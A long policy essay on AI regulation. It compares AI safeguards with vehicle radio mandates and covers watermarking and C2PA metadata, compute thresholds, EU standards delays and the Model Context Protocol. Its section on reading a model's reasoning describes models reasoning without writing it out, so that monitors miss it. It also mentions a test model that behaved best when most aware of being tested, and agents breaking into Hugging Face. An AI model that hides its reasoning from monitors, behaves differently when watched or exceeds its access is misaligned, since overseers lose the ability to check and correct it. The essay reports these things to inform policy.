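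Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their plans for specified emergencies. The plans could differ but would have to be compatible. Compatibility is easier to achieve for documents than for radios, because software can translate one company's report into another's format.

Mengesha thinks that openness about plans might improve coordination substantially, even without legal commitments. This is plausible where companies mainly need to know what others will do, such as whom they will contact and what they will call the problem. It is less plausible where a company promises to withdraw a profitable model, because it would be tempted to break that promise. For such promises, Mengesha suggests bonds that companies would forfeit if they failed to act. In the testing example, a bond of more than 1 would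 have the same effect as a fine.

### The argument from driverless cars

Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, who work at policy groups that favour light regulation, use the example of self-driving cars to argue against early AI rules in the Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026). In 2017 Congress considered two bills to set national rules for these cars and override some state rules, but passed neither. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer accept that the bills would not have prevented all those deaths, but believe introducing the cars sooner would have saved many lives. They count more than 1,500 pending AI proposals across the country, and want Congress to stop states regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models.

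Delaying self-driving cars can lead to avoidable deaths, though few of the cars were ready for the public in 2017, so the number of deaths is hard to estimate. But a self-driving car can protect its passengers without help from other cars, so its makers mainly needed permission to sell it. Vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication needed someone to make carmakers install it together. The harm from delay is therefore an argument against rules that hold back self-contained safeguards, but it can be an argument for a mandate when a safeguard depends on everyone taking part.

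Frazier and Thierer's case for a single national framework is strongest for shared formats. If states required different marks on AI pictures, software built to find one mark might miss the others. The case is weakest for costly precautions such as testing, because if Congress barred state testing rules without passing its own, the main remaining deterrents to skipping tests would be lawsuits and damage to a firm's reputation.

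## Marking AI-generated content

A viewer sees a label saying that AI made a picture only if several companies support it. The company that runs the image generator has to mark the picture, the platform where it is posted has to keep the mark, and the viewer's software has to read the mark and display the label. Platforms often supply that software too, but they can keep a mark without displaying the label.

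Marking AI-generated content, also called provenance marking, is the AI safeguard closest to DSRC. But a carmaker that fitted a DSRC radio at least gave its own customers a chance of receiving warnings, while an AI company that marks its images mostly helps people who see them on other companies' platforms. Those platforms may lose viewers by showing the label.

### Signed metadata

Metadata is information that a file carries alongside its main content, such as the date a camera adds to a photo. The leading format for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose hundreds of members include Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok, according to The Washington Post. The public name for these records is Content Credentials. They work like this:

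1. The generator makes a picture and writes a short record saying that AI made it.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture, and adds the hash to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key and attaches a certificate showing whose key it is.
4. The viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature and certificate. If they match, the software can show the record.

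NHTSA planned much the same signing system for messages between cars. The system has the same weakness when used to mark AI-generated content, because a company could sign a false record.

The record is also easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't copy the metadata, and saving the file in another format may drop it. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) says a fundamental problem with the C2PA approach is that users can easily remove the metadata before posting. Social media platforms routinely strip metadata from uploads themselves, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026).

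### Statistical watermarks

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, so it survives copying. In a picture, it consists of tiny pixel changes that people can't see but software can detect. Google's system, SynthID, has versions for pictures and text.

Text watermarking works because a language model often has several equally good choices for its next word, such as "big" or "large". Normally the model picks one at random. A watermarking model instead picks using a secret key and the preceding few words. Someone with the key can later check whether the words in a passage match the choices the key would have produced.

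In a simplified version, the key marks every possible next word as heads or tails depending on the words before it, so "big" might be heads in one sentence and tails in the next. A person writing without the key will use heads words about half the time, or about 100 times in a 200-word passage.

Now suppose a watermarking model writes 200 words, and at 60 of them it can choose either a heads word or a tails word and always picks heads. The other 140 words split evenly, so the detector counts 60 + 70 = 130 heads. Unmarked text would reach 130 by chance only about once in 75,000 passages, so the count is fairly strong evidence that the model wrote this one.

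Shorter passages give much weaker evidence. With the same proportions, a 20-word passage would have 13 heads, which unmarked text reaches about 13 per cent of the time. Factual writing is also harder to mark because it leaves the model fewer free choices. With only 10 free choices in 200 words, the detector would count about 105 heads, which unmarked text reaches about a quarter of the time.

*How Claude’s text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a version of SynthID that Anthropic uses for its Claude models. Light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but rewriting every word will. The watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

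Image watermarks are sturdier. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* lists SynthID's image version as more than 99 per cent robust to common edits, but warns that no watermark is secure against a determined attacker who knows the system's internals.

Watermarks are harder to share than DSRC messages because their keys must stay secret. Any DSRC radio could read messages from any other, but Anthropic's key can't be used to detect watermarks in text from Google's models, even if both companies use the same method. If the companies published their keys so that everyone could check for watermarks, attackers could use the keys to remove or forge the watermarks.

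Metadata and watermarks can compensate for each other's weaknesses. For example, a watermark can point to a stored copy of the signed record, so software can recover the record after a platform strips it. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) tests watermarks for this purpose, along with fingerprints, which identify a picture by its features without adding anything to it. But two marks can conflict, for example if the metadata identifies a camera as the picture's source and the watermark labels the picture as AI-generated.

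### Which companies write marks

Before marking became a legal duty, most image generators marked their output inadequately or not at all. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used systems and found that 38 per cent had adequate watermarking and 8 per cent adequately labelled deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people or events. These are shares of systems, so the share of images with marks would have been higher if the most popular generators were more likely to mark them.

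Text watermarks spread even more slowly, although the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the basic method in 2022. OpenAI developed one but decided not to use it, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026). Anthropic announced its own in August 2026, saying it was meant to comply with the European Union's AI Act.

Watermarking's effects on speed, price and quality are unlikely to explain the delay. Anthropic says watermarking has a negligible effect on speed and doesn't raise the price. Google compared users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers and found no significant difference in quality. A more likely reason is that a company's own customers gain little from the mark, and some would rather not have it.

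The EU's marking requirement also changes what people outside Europe receive. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a lasting way to limit the watermark by region. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks on all of Anthropic's current models and many older ones, though the mark may be unreliable on six of the older models if a developer changes certain settings. Claude also attaches Content Credentials to pictures and other supported files.

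By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part of the EU's voluntary code of practice that covers adding and detecting marks, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI and the image company Midjourney are not on the list, but the legal duty to mark content doesn't depend on signing the code.

Detectors are less available than marks. Anyone can use Anthropic's free tool to check a file for Content Credentials, but only approved organisations, such as regulators, news media and researchers, can use the company's text watermark detector. On 12 August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that it had found detectors for six of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of them. Many of the companies' systems may still have been covered by the EU's grace period for older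 products.

### Tests of social media platforms

In 2025 The Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and posted it on eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that AI had made it, and the notice was hard to find, according to *Platform Transparency Falters*. Most of the others removed or ignored the video's metadata. The test used one video, so it is weak evidence of how often each platform fails.

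Indicator has run two larger audits. In the first, published in October 2025, it spent three weeks posting AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts, or 33 per cent. Pinterest did best, at 55 per cent. TikTok labelled content from its own AI tool but nothing else, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

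The second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* gives these results:

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

*AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports that every platform except Instagram had improved its labelling since October. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's tools. Some labelling failures began with the tool that generated the image. Meta apparently wasn't adding Content Credentials to pictures from its meta.ai site, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee.

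The audits were an easy test for platforms because they used well-known tools and nobody tried to disguise the content. But they predate the legal duties that began in August 2026, so platforms may be doing better now. They also measured only whether a label appeared. A missing label might mean that the generator never wrote a mark, that the platform stripped it, or that the platform read it but didn't show a label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped create C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

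Platforms have a commercial reason not to show that content is AI-generated. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge has pointed to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. A platform that labels AI content conspicuously could therefore lose views to one that doesn't. This makes platforms more like the advertisers who ignored Do Not Track than like carmakers waiting for each other. Even if every generator marked its content perfectly, some platforms might prefer not to show the mark.

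A small label may avoid that problem because it has little effect. In a Canadian study, The Dais' *Human or AI*, small labels made no meaningful difference to whether people trusted or shared AI content. A label that covered the whole screen until the user dismissed it reduced exposure to that content, but no social media platform uses one.

### How losses multiply

Suppose 60 per cent of AI pictures come from generators that mark them, platforms preserve 50 per cent of those marks, and viewers' software displays 40 per cent of the marks that remain. If these chances are independent, viewers would see labels on only 12 per cent of AI pictures (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4), so moderate progress at each stage would still leave most pictures unlabelled.

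Fixing the weakest step helps most. If every generator wrote marks but nothing else changed, 20 per cent of AI pictures would arrive labelled. If instead all software displayed the marks it received, 30 per cent would. A backup watermark would also help. If it let platforms recover half of the marks they now lose, they would preserve 75 per cent of marks, and 18 per cent of pictures would arrive labelled.

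The steps probably aren't independent. In the March audit, some platforms labelled everything from OpenAI but missed much of other companies' content. With the same three rates, the share of labelled pictures could be as high as 40 per cent if the platforms that display marks mostly receive marked pictures, or close to zero if the best-marked pictures go to platforms that ignore marks.

A label on an AI picture is useful even if most AI pictures lack one, but a missing label means little until nearly all AI pictures are labelled. Suppose half of the pictures in someone's feed come from AI and 12 per cent of those carry a label. Out of 100 pictures, 6 are labelled AI pictures, 44 are unlabelled AI pictures, and 50 are genuine. An unlabelled picture then has a 47 per cent chance of being AI, barely below the 50 per cent chance for any picture in the feed. If 90 per cent of the AI pictures had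 labels, that chance would fall to 9 per cent.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to add machine-readable marks to the text, images, audio and video it generates. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The rule is technology-neutral because it requires these four qualities without naming a format.

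The duty to mark AI-generated content took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December, a much shorter delay than the EU gave its rules for high-risk AI. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must also label them visibly. The same applies to AI-generated text published on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

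The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) gives companies a recognised way to comply. According to the European Commission, companies that don't sign it have to show by other means that their methods are adequate, and each national authority will judge that separately. The code asks for both signed metadata and a watermark on most content. Ordinary text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs neither. Companies may use another technique if they can prove it works at least as well.

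The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC says no other technology meets the code's metadata requirements, so a neutral rule has in practice favoured one format. Unlike NHTSA's proposal, however, the code lets companies replace that format without waiting for a new law.

The code sets a deadline of 2 February 2027 for making watermark detectors work together. Companies can do this through a common method for querying each other's detectors, a public signal in the content showing which detector to use, a shared detector, or something comparable. They don't have to use the same watermark. If a company replaces its detector, the new one must still recognise content the company marked earlier.

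The code is weakest on preserving metadata, where the audits found the most trouble. It only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve it, and it defines "encouraged" as purely voluntary.

California delayed its AI Transparency Act, which addresses platforms directly, from January to August 2026. Since 2 August, companies covered by the act have had to put a hidden mark in AI pictures, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detector, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). These duties don't cover text.

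From 1 January 2027, *California Assembly Bill 853*, a 2025 amendment, requires large platforms to look for origin data that follows "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards body. Platforms must also show users whether AI made or altered the content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act including design requirements for large online platforms*. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users mark what they record. The bill names no format, but its wording about specifications clearly favours one that is already popular, such as C2PA.

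California changed the act again on 30 September 2026, less than two months after it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the new law, SB 1000, applies immediately and removes an exemption for generators with a million or fewer monthly users. It also rewrites several duties on detection and origin data. A company that built its system for the August rules may have had to revise it by October, a small example of the regulatory drift that carmakers complained about.

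China has the most specific rules. Its labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 together with a compulsory national standard, GB 45438-2025. AI services must put a visible label on content that could mislead people and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The standard sets the format of the hidden label, including fields for the company that made the content and an identifying number. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. Platforms must check files for the hidden label and tell users when they find it. If they don't find one but detect other signs that the content is AI-generated, they must tell users they suspect it is.

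| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators' duty began | August 2026; December 2026 for older systems | August 2026 | September 2025 |
| Covers text | Yes | No | Yes |
| Platforms' role | Encouraged to keep metadata | Detect and disclose marks from January 2027, under the 2025 amendment | Check for hidden labels and tell users |
| Format | Law sets results; code asks for signed metadata and watermarks | Law sets results; platforms look for widely adopted specifications | National standard fixes the metadata format |

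China's metadata format differs from C2PA's, but this matters less than the split between DSRC and C-V2X, where a car would have needed a second radio to support both. A generator can write both kinds of metadata in one file, and a platform can add support for both with a software update.

### Whether to require one format now

The main argument for a single format is that it would make marks less work to read. If 20 generators each use their own mark and 50 platforms want to read them all, the companies have to build and maintain 1,000 connections. With one common format they need 70, one for each company. IPTC says fact-checkers currently have to upload a picture to each AI company's detector in turn. A small platform is unlikely to do that for every post.

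Supporters also argue that companies have had long enough to act voluntarily. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's act, told Indicator the March audit showed that voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, said platforms have the talent to adopt C2PA immediately and "simply need the will to prioritize it". IPTC promotes metadata standards, so it has an interest in this view, but the results for OpenAI's content support it. Three platforms labelled all of that content, so they could evidently read marks at scale.

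The case for waiting is that the technology is still changing. C2PA was on version 2.2 in May 2025 and version 2.4 by April 2026. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from signed metadata, the standards needed to make marks interoperable don't exist yet. If a law had required a particular watermark in 2024, companies might now have to keep using it even if researchers had found a sturdier one. Anyone who learned to remove a single compulsory watermark could also remove it from every company's pictures.

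These arguments apply mainly to watermarks. A public metadata format is fairly safe to standardise because its security depends on keeping each company's signing key secret, not the format. Attackers can strip the metadata whatever format it uses. Watermarks are riskier to standardise, but companies can keep different ones and agree only on how to query each other's detectors. The EU's code takes roughly this approach.

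Waiting also creates a problem that DSRC's critics didn't have to consider. Old cars are eventually scrapped, but an unmarked picture can circulate indefinitely, and nobody can reliably add a mark once copies have spread. A poor format that software can still read in ten years is better than no mark. This argument is much stronger for metadata, which is easy to keep supporting, than for a watermark that attackers have already learned to remove.

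A common or better format would not give platforms a reason to display the marks. If labels reduce engagement, a platform could fully support C2PA and still bury the marks in its menus. The duties that California and China impose on platforms may therefore do more for labelling than any choice of format.

### People who avoid marks

The most common objection to marking is that people who want to deceive will avoid or remove the marks. The EU's code largely accepts this for open-source systems, whose providers need only advise users against tampering with metadata, while other signatories must prohibit it.

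Marking can still catch careless deception. The law puts the duty on the company that runs the generator, so a fake picture made with a popular tool gets a mark whether or not its maker wants one. Some people will not know about the mark or will not bother to remove it. Marks also let platforms label the large amount of AI content that people post without meaning to deceive, though this does little about fraud or political fakes. Nobody seems to have measured how much deceptive content comes from tools that add marks, which would be the most useful figure for settling the argument.

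Another reply is to mark genuine pictures instead. If cameras signed every photo, a news organisation could prove that its pictures were real without the cooperation of people who make fakes. California's rule for cameras is a step toward this. But a signature helps a photographer only if editing software and platforms preserve it, so the same chain has to work. And until nearly all cameras sign their photos, genuine pictures from older phones will look suspicious.

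Signed photos can endanger people who need to stay anonymous, such as someone filming police violence. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, objected that a draft of the EU's code did not address privacy in its section on signed metadata. It thought companies would interpret data protection law in different ways without clearer guidance. The final code encourages companies to add extra metadata, but tells them to leave out privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or a user asks for it.

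Dishonest users can also exploit the marks. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photo could make a trivial change with an AI editor and get a valid AI mark. Software that displayed only "AI" would then mislead viewers about a real event. The EU's code encourages companies to record what kind of edit their system made, which would let the software show that AI had brightened a photo rather than generated it.

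## AI safety rules tied to measures that go out of date

A law that names the wrong format for marking AI pictures does limited damage, because companies can update their software to read a second one. A rule that relies on a measure of danger can fail unnoticed, because developers still comply with it even when the measure no longer identifies the models lawmakers were worried about.

DSRC's critics said regulators had settled its technical details too early, and AI lawmakers could make the same mistake by tying rules to training compute or to models' written reasoning. The European Union did nearly the reverse for high-risk AI, passing the law before settling the technical details, which were then late.

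### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

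Compute appealed to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before training starts. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a cluster of 30,000 chips takes about 96 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the developer could tell months ahead that the law would apply. Nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. More compute had also generally meant a more capable model, and a high threshold kept small companies outside the rules.

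In December 2026 Anthropic gave lawmakers reason to doubt the 10²⁶ threshold. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan thinks better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability, according to a Chinese report on the disclosure, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any one training run. Companies still need enormous amounts of computing to run experiments and produce training data, but the thresholds don't count a company's total.

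The word "most" allows for exceptions, and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic's very strongest models could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The post itself raised a wider concern about proposals for international agreements, some of which assume that inspectors can find dangerous training by watching large computing clusters. Inspectors will miss a dangerous model if it needs less computing than they watch for.

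In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has urged lawmakers to use 10²⁵ for large developers. It believes this would affect Anthropic more than most rivals because it trains more efficiently than they do. Outsiders can't check that because the rivals keep their figures secret.

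Lowering the threshold would help for a while. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. Matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would then take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. A threshold of 10²⁵ would start to miss such models soon after that, and in the meantime it would also cover many weaker models.

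Even so, a bad threshold is much easier to fix than a bad radio. Lowering a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations doesn't make anyone's equipment useless, and one developer's compliance doesn't depend on another's. It is harder to notice that the threshold needs to change. Anthropic says outsiders had usually overestimated its training compute, so they may have believed that the American thresholds covered models that fell below them.

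### Measures that might replace compute

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts text during the first stage of training, so lower is better. Companies would not pass each limit until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

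Kaplan objects that loss misses everything a model gains in the second stage, reinforcement learning, when the developer rewards it for doing tasks well. 机器之心 compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
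| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that stopped any model with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also thinks developers could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. To lower a model's score on a broad set of ability tests, they would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors are more likely to catch that lie.

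A third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, the ones with stronger pretraining misbehaved less. Kaplan treats this as only early evidence, because the best-behaved model was also the most aware that it might be in a test.

Ability scores also go out of date, because models get close to the highest score a test allows. The newsletter Understanding AI describes this happening to MMLU, once a standard exam for language models. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93 per cent. A law covering models that scored over 85 per cent would have applied to GPT-4, but the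 exam couldn't have shown regulators how much more powerful later models were.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track ability scores and the use of AI in AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three such measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides up its computing. Several measures are harder to game than one, but these come from inside the company, so a regulator would need access to its systems to check them.

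### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A developer can have a second model read this reasoning and, if it reveals a harmful plan, step in before the first model carries it out. The reasoning can also show whether a bad result was deliberate, which is hard to tell from the result alone.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by a large group of AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio, called the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought a unique opportunity for safety. It warned that this ability might be fragile and urged developers to consider how their technical choices would affect it.

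Evidence from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, supports this warning. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind the report, that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

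One reason is that models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models that AISI tested managed only six-minute problems. AISI still considers monitoring useful.

Expert opinion also changed quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' lack of control over their written reasoning as reassuring. Eight months later, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, also from OpenAI, concluded that models would become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they became more intelligent. Better pretraining helps them reason without writing, and reinforcement learning can increase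 their control over what they write.

Suppose a law required developers to screen every model's written reasoning. A monitor catches 90 per cent of harmful plans that appear in the text, and 50 per cent of those it has to infer from the model's actions. If 80 per cent of plans appear in the text, the monitor catches 82 per cent overall. If that share falls to 40 per cent, it catches only 66 per cent, even though the developer complies with the law equally well. If regulators punished companies when their models' reasoning looked suspicious, companies would have a reason to train models to write harmless-looking text.

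But a rule about reasoning might help keep the measure useful, because the readability of a model's reasoning depends partly on how its developer builds and trains it. A rule about DSRC could not have done the same, because mobile phones and sensors improved regardless of what the FCC required of DSRC. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue that advances in capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. If readable reasoning makes a model slower or less capable, keeping it puts a company at a disadvantage, as lengthy safety testing does, and companies may preserve it only if a law binds all of them.

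Such a law would be safer if it required effective monitoring rather than a particular kind of text. Developers could then switch to another method if written reasoning stopped being informative. Regulators would still need to test the monitoring, and developers might learn to pass the test without catching many problems in practice.

### European standards that came late

The EU left most of the technical detail in its rules for high-risk AI to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a system follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

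The AI Act requires software for screening job applicants, for example, to be suitably accurate, but a company that makes such software can't tell from the act how many mistakes are too many or how to count them. A standard can give the company a procedure to follow. Without one, the company can still comply, but doing so costs more and is less certain, because it has to devise its own tests and defend them to an authority that may disagree.

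*AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated guide from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), sets out the delays. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on how AI providers manage quality, came out in October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* identifies it as EN 18286:2026.

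| | Original date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for high-risk AI | April 2025 | One published in October 2026, others still in development |
| Rules for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The law firm Cooley calls the late standards the main reason for postponing the rules on stand-alone systems. Another reason was that governments were slow to name the national authorities that would enforce the act, as Niestadt (2026) notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament.

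The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for stand-alone systems would have applied, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Companies that had counted on a delay saved the money that others had spent preparing for August, sixteen months early. Carmakers similarly learned from NHTSA's unfinished mandate that waiting can save money.

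The new dates may also be tight. The original plan would have given companies about fifteen months between the standards and the first deadline. To allow the same time before December 2027, the standards bodies needed to finish by about September 2026, but only one standard had appeared by the end of October.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. If so, standards delivered on time would have made the rules clearer but no more worthwhile.

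The delay shows that DSRC isn't a simple argument for leaving technology open. The FCC fixed details as small as antenna height long before any carmaker needed them, while the EU set its deadline before anyone had written the standards companies would rely on to meet it. India's draft V2V mandate has the same weakness as the EU's deadline, since its compulsory date is public but its technical standard isn't finished.

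### How quickly AI moves

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, illustrate how much can change during such delays. METR measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The figure was about one hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours by November 2026.

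The two figures come from different sets of tasks, and the later set is newer and harder, so models may not have improved exactly 27-fold. METR itself estimates that the length doubles about every 3.6 months. The EU postponed its rules for stand-alone systems by sixteen months, and at that pace the length would grow about 22-fold in that time.

The tasks are mostly software work, so the result doesn't show that a standard for hiring software goes out of date just as quickly. An employer may use the same simple program for years. The result matters more for rules about the most capable models. The Commission hasn't yet asked for harmonised standards for these models and instead points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which doesn't give them the same legal presumption.

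A delay like the Commission's 41-month wait for its first AI standard would have mattered much less for vehicle radio than for AI, because the content of a crash warning hardly changes.

### Ways to keep a rule current

*Outcome-based duties* are technology-neutral rules, like the American law on automatic train braking. But a train collision is easy to recognise, whereas experts disagree about whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, warned that AI capability evaluations were not on track to play the role policymakers expected. A developer may also not know that a duty applies until after training the model.

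Compute can still serve as an easy first filter. The AI Act works roughly this way. A developer can argue that a model above the 10²⁵ threshold doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a powerful model below it as one that does. This means more work for officials, who have to judge individual models and defend their decisions.

*Versioned standards* let a law refer to a numbered edition and set a date by which companies must move to the next. This suits safety tests, since a developer can move to a new test without waiting for anyone else. Shared formats are harder to update. If half of AI agents carried a new kind of ID and half of websites could read only the old kind, a quarter of their encounters would fail. Websites that adopted the new format would have to keep reading old IDs, perhaps for years, even if the old format had security flaws that the new one was meant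 to fix.

Whoever writes the next version also gains considerable power. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards bodies work. Openness would let outsiders see whether companies were weakening the standards, but it could also delay a process that is already late.

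*Expiry dates* force lawmakers to reconsider a number. But a rule that must be renewed repeatedly may well lapse, so companies may put off spending money to comply. It would be better if only the number expired and the duty stayed. If lawmakers did nothing, the threshold could fall automatically to a stricter figure, which would give developers a reason to ask for a review, though that figure might be badly wrong.

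*Delegated updates* let officials change details without a new law. The Commission can revise the 10²⁵ figure this way, whereas California's number is in the statute, so legislators have to amend it. Delegation is faster, but companies have to guess what officials will do next. For example, the FCC used its existing powers to take the 5.9 GHz band away from DSRC.

The EU has already debated this trade-off. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start only after it had confirmed that the standards were ready, with up to six or twelve months' further notice. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates make planning easier, but companies could again face a deadline without standards unless the EU postpones the rules a second time.

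### The case for technical detail

Defenders of detailed rules reply that nobody can check compliance with a vague one. Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced this problem in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* when they considered a limit on the computing that companies use to make AI more capable. Such a limit has to define which work counts. Companies will relabel their work to escape the limit, and experts have to be able to agree on how the definition applies.

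Westover and Sheffield note that counting everything an AI company does would meet those conditions but would also limit safety research. They therefore propose a narrower definition that deliberately errs on the side of counting too much. It would still limit some safety work, but they prefer that to letting capability research escape the limit. Their choice is reasonable if the aim is to slow progress, though safety teams that lose computing power might disagree.

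Interoperability needs even more detail. Engineers in the Ann Arbor trial found that the published radio standards were too loose to ensure it. A law that only required AI companies to make their agents "identifiable" would leave websites with dozens of incompatible IDs.

Fixing details too early is therefore much riskier for shared formats than for thresholds and tests. Lawmakers can start with a rough compute threshold and correct it later, provided they require developers to report the figures needed to tell whether it is failing. Every correction to a shared format affects everyone who has already adopted it, so there is a stronger case for waiting until several companies have products that work together before making the format compulsory.

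## Whether AI firms can agree on safeguards without a mandate

Rival AI companies already use shared formats to connect their agents, though no law required them to. Companies can also sign joint pledges, as six did at the White House in September 2026, or help government bodies write voluntary standards. So far they have agreed most readily when the first company to act benefited immediately.

### Open protocols for AI agents

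The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect an AI model to outside tools and data. Anthropic published it in November 2024 for anyone to use free of charge. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to find a free hour in their calendar:

1. The chatbot's app connects to a program called an MCP server, which has access to the calendar.
2. The server sends a list of what it can do, such as read or add appointments, with a description of each in ordinary language.
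3. The model picks the right action, and the app sends the request to the server.
4. The server looks up the calendar and sends back the result, which the model uses in its answer.

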